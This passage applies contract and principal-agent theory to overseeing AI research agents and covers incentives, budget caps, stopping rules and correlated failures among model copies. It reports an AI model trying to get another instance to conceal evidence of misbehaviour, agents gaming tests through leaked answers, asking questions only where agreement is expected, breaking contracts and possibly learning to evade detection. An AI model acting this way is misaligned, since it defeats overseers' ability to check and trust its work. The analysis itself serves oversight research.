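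People fill the gaps in their contracts with norms from outside the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects a penalty or criticism for breaking it. A robot with the same reward knocks the vase over. Similarly, a person asked for a cheaper training method understands that the method shouldn't work only because the test answers leaked into the training data. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think any robust solution will require AI systems that can consult such norms, but they don't claim to know how to build these systems.

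In the meantime, developers can draw on some results on incomplete contracts. When parts of a job are hard to measure, it can be better to reward the measurable part less. For example, a school may pay teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores so that they don't neglect everything else. Similarly, rewarding a research agent less for passing tests might give it less reason to extract them.

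Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that an AI system's willingness to ask for human input could indicate how closely its goals match the principal's, because a system loses more by being overruled if its goals are further from the principal's. But a system could learn to ask only where it expects agreement, so the principal can't rely on the number of questions alone. For example, a research agent that asked whether to continue only when the answer was obvious would look cooperative without showing whether it shared the principal's goals.

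*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested whether language models respond to incentives, using two models and 60 office-assistant tasks, for 240 runs in all. Promises and warnings in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the agent more computing resources raised its success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost.

Su describes allocations of computing as equivalent to pay, provided that they depend on the agent's verified record. The experiment is weak evidence for that view, because more computing helps an agent whether or not it wants to earn it. The evidence that history-dependent allocations improve behaviour comes from Su's simulation, in which agents are programmed to respond to incentives.

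The extra computing was also poor value on those tasks. The cheap setting costs 1.7 units per success and the expensive one 4.8, so retrying with the cheap setting costs about a third as much per success, as long as the user can recognise a failure and a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The expensive setting is better value only if the cheap one succeeds less than 21 per cent of the time.

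Language models respond to contracts in games where the prompt describes the payoffs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) found that models playing principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust. But *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that models broke contracts when it was convenient. Prohibitions in the prompt made this less common, but often substantially reduced what the contracts achieved.

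Payment still matters to the company that sells the agent's work. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent chooses a model and how much computing to use, and the principal can't see its effort. Billing by computing used gives the agent a weak incentive to choose well, so the principal offers a share of the value produced. Once the share passes a threshold, the agent switches to a different model. This analysis applies most naturally when the agent includes the company behind the software, because the company keeps the money.

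Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, relax another assumption, that the agent knows what it wants. Their agent learns the value of each option from experience. If it currently estimates one approach at 0.6 and another at 0.4, the principal can get it to choose the second by paying slightly more than 0.2, but she can't see the estimates. With their method, her total loss, compared with knowing the estimates, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so after a hundred times as many rounds her average loss per round is about a tenth as large. The method works for an agent whose preferences change as it learns, but not for one that doesn't respond to payment.

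Replacing an agent also has different effects in different models. In Su's theory, an agent works hard today partly because it expects to be there tomorrow, so replacing it removes that reason. In Klein's, replacement saves money because an agent that won't be there tomorrow can't put off work. The effects differ because Klein's principal gives each agent enough reward now to make it work, while Su's relies partly on future rewards. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that most agents based on language models exist for a single task, so a threat of later punishment can't influence them. Ye and Tan therefore put the terms into the software that runs the agent, which ends the run when it exceeds a limit.

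### Copies that fail together

Running several copies of an agent makes the right time to stop come sooner, but the earlier calculation assumed that the copies' attempts are independent. Copies of one model have learned from the same data, so some sound ideas may be beyond all of them. In that case, once nine copies have failed, a tenth failure adds little evidence that the idea is unsound.

Suppose a certain share of sound ideas are too hard for every copy of the model, and the copies' attempts at the other sound ideas are independent. The principal should then stop the copies when the probability that the idea is both sound and within the model's ability falls to 0.2.

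| Share of sound ideas beyond the model's reach | Days of work before stopping | With four copies | Probability that the idea is sound when she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 3.5 days | 0.20 |
| One in five | 9.8 | 2.5 days | 0.33 |
| Half | 2.9 | 0.7 days | 0.47 |

If half of the sound ideas are out of the agent's reach, the principal should stop the copies after less than three days of work. The idea is then still almost as promising as it was at the start, so it may be worth giving to a different AI model or a person. In the earlier models of delegation, stopping the agent and abandoning the project are the same decision.

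The mathematical conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* are a real example. GPT-6 Astra repeatedly failed to solve some of them, but at least twelve of those had been solved by the end of October, so its failures were poor evidence that nobody could solve them.

Halac and colleagues' result about combined effort in contests still holds if the principal counts only effort that doesn't duplicate what other copies of the agent do. She can estimate the overlap by testing several copies on problems whose answers she knows. If they all fail on the same problems, she should count them as little more than one agent.

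Using one copy to check another has the same weakness. A different model or a person is a safer check, because copies may overlook the same flaw and may help one another hide it. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI reported from its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

### Evidence the principal cannot check

In the worked example, the principal recognises a result as soon as it arrives. In much open-ended research, she can find out whether the agent has succeeded only by paying experts to examine everything at the end. She therefore can't save money by ending the project at the first success, and has to choose a fixed length in advance. With the same figures, the best length is 9.2 days, because after that another day costs more than the expected value it adds.

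Her expected profit is about 5,800 dollars before she pays the experts, compared with 8,100 if she could see a success immediately. If she kept the original limit of 13.9 days, she would earn 4,900. She still sets a time limit, but a shorter one, even though she learns nothing during the run.

The principal also has to know what a lack of bad evidence means. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour. But METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less often in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A research agent with no detected fakes may be honest or may be better at faking. To tell the difference, the principal needs some results she can check independently of what the agent shows her.

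The models also assume that the principal keeps to her limit. Software can help by ending the run automatically, but she can still start another, and may want to if a competitor is still working on the same idea.

Suppose a rival works on the idea at the same speed, never stops, and would announce a success. Only the first to succeed gets the $50,000. Each day without an announcement is then evidence against the idea from two projects, so the principal should stop sooner than she would without a rival.

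| Situation | Cutoff belief | Days before she should stop |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.20 | 13.9 |
| A rival, whose success would only cost her the prize | 0.20 | 6.9 |
| A rival, whose success would cost her another $50,000 | 0.10 | 11.0 |

A rival that continues gives her a reason to run the project longer than 13.9 days only if the rival's success would cost her more than 120,000 dollars on top of the lost prize. This assumes that she and the rival are testing the same idea and that the rival wouldn't hide a success. If the rival uses the same AI model, its failures also add less evidence, for the same reason that extra copies of the model do.

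### The case for a simple cap

A principal can put a hard limit on spending without knowing what the agent wants, whether pay would influence it, or whether the next version will behave the same way. Suppose she gives the whole project $14,000. The budget doesn't grow if the agent reports a fake intermediate success, and any new branch draws on the same money. Four copies of the agent spend it four times as fast as one.

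Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. This went on for eleven days before anyone noticed and cost 47,000 dollars. A cap would have prevented most of that cost whatever the cause. In Ye and Tan's system, a run ends as soon as it uses up any of its allowances, such as tokens, searches or time. An agent that delegates work can't give its helpers more in total than it has itself. In their tests of repetitive tasks, the limits cut token use by 90 per cent and made it far more predictable, and no group of agents exceeded its shared budget.

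The software has to enforce the limit, because earlier work that Ye and Tan cite found that language models often exceed a tight budget that appears only in the prompt. Ye and Tan compared eight common agent frameworks, and all of them already let a user set a maximum number of iterations.

The principal needs some of the theory to choose the amount of a cap, but the worked example suggests that rough estimates are enough. If she has no idea what a success would be worth, the cap still limits how much she can lose on computing, but she can't tell whether that money is well spent.

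The cap also limits only what passes through the budget. It doesn't stop the principal from accepting a false result on the third day and building on it for a year, or limit the damage an agent can do with its permissions. In Su's model, the risk of an incident grows with the square of the agent's authority level over outside tools, so an agent at level 4 carries four times the risk of one at level 2, even if both cost the same to run. She has to set those permissions separately.
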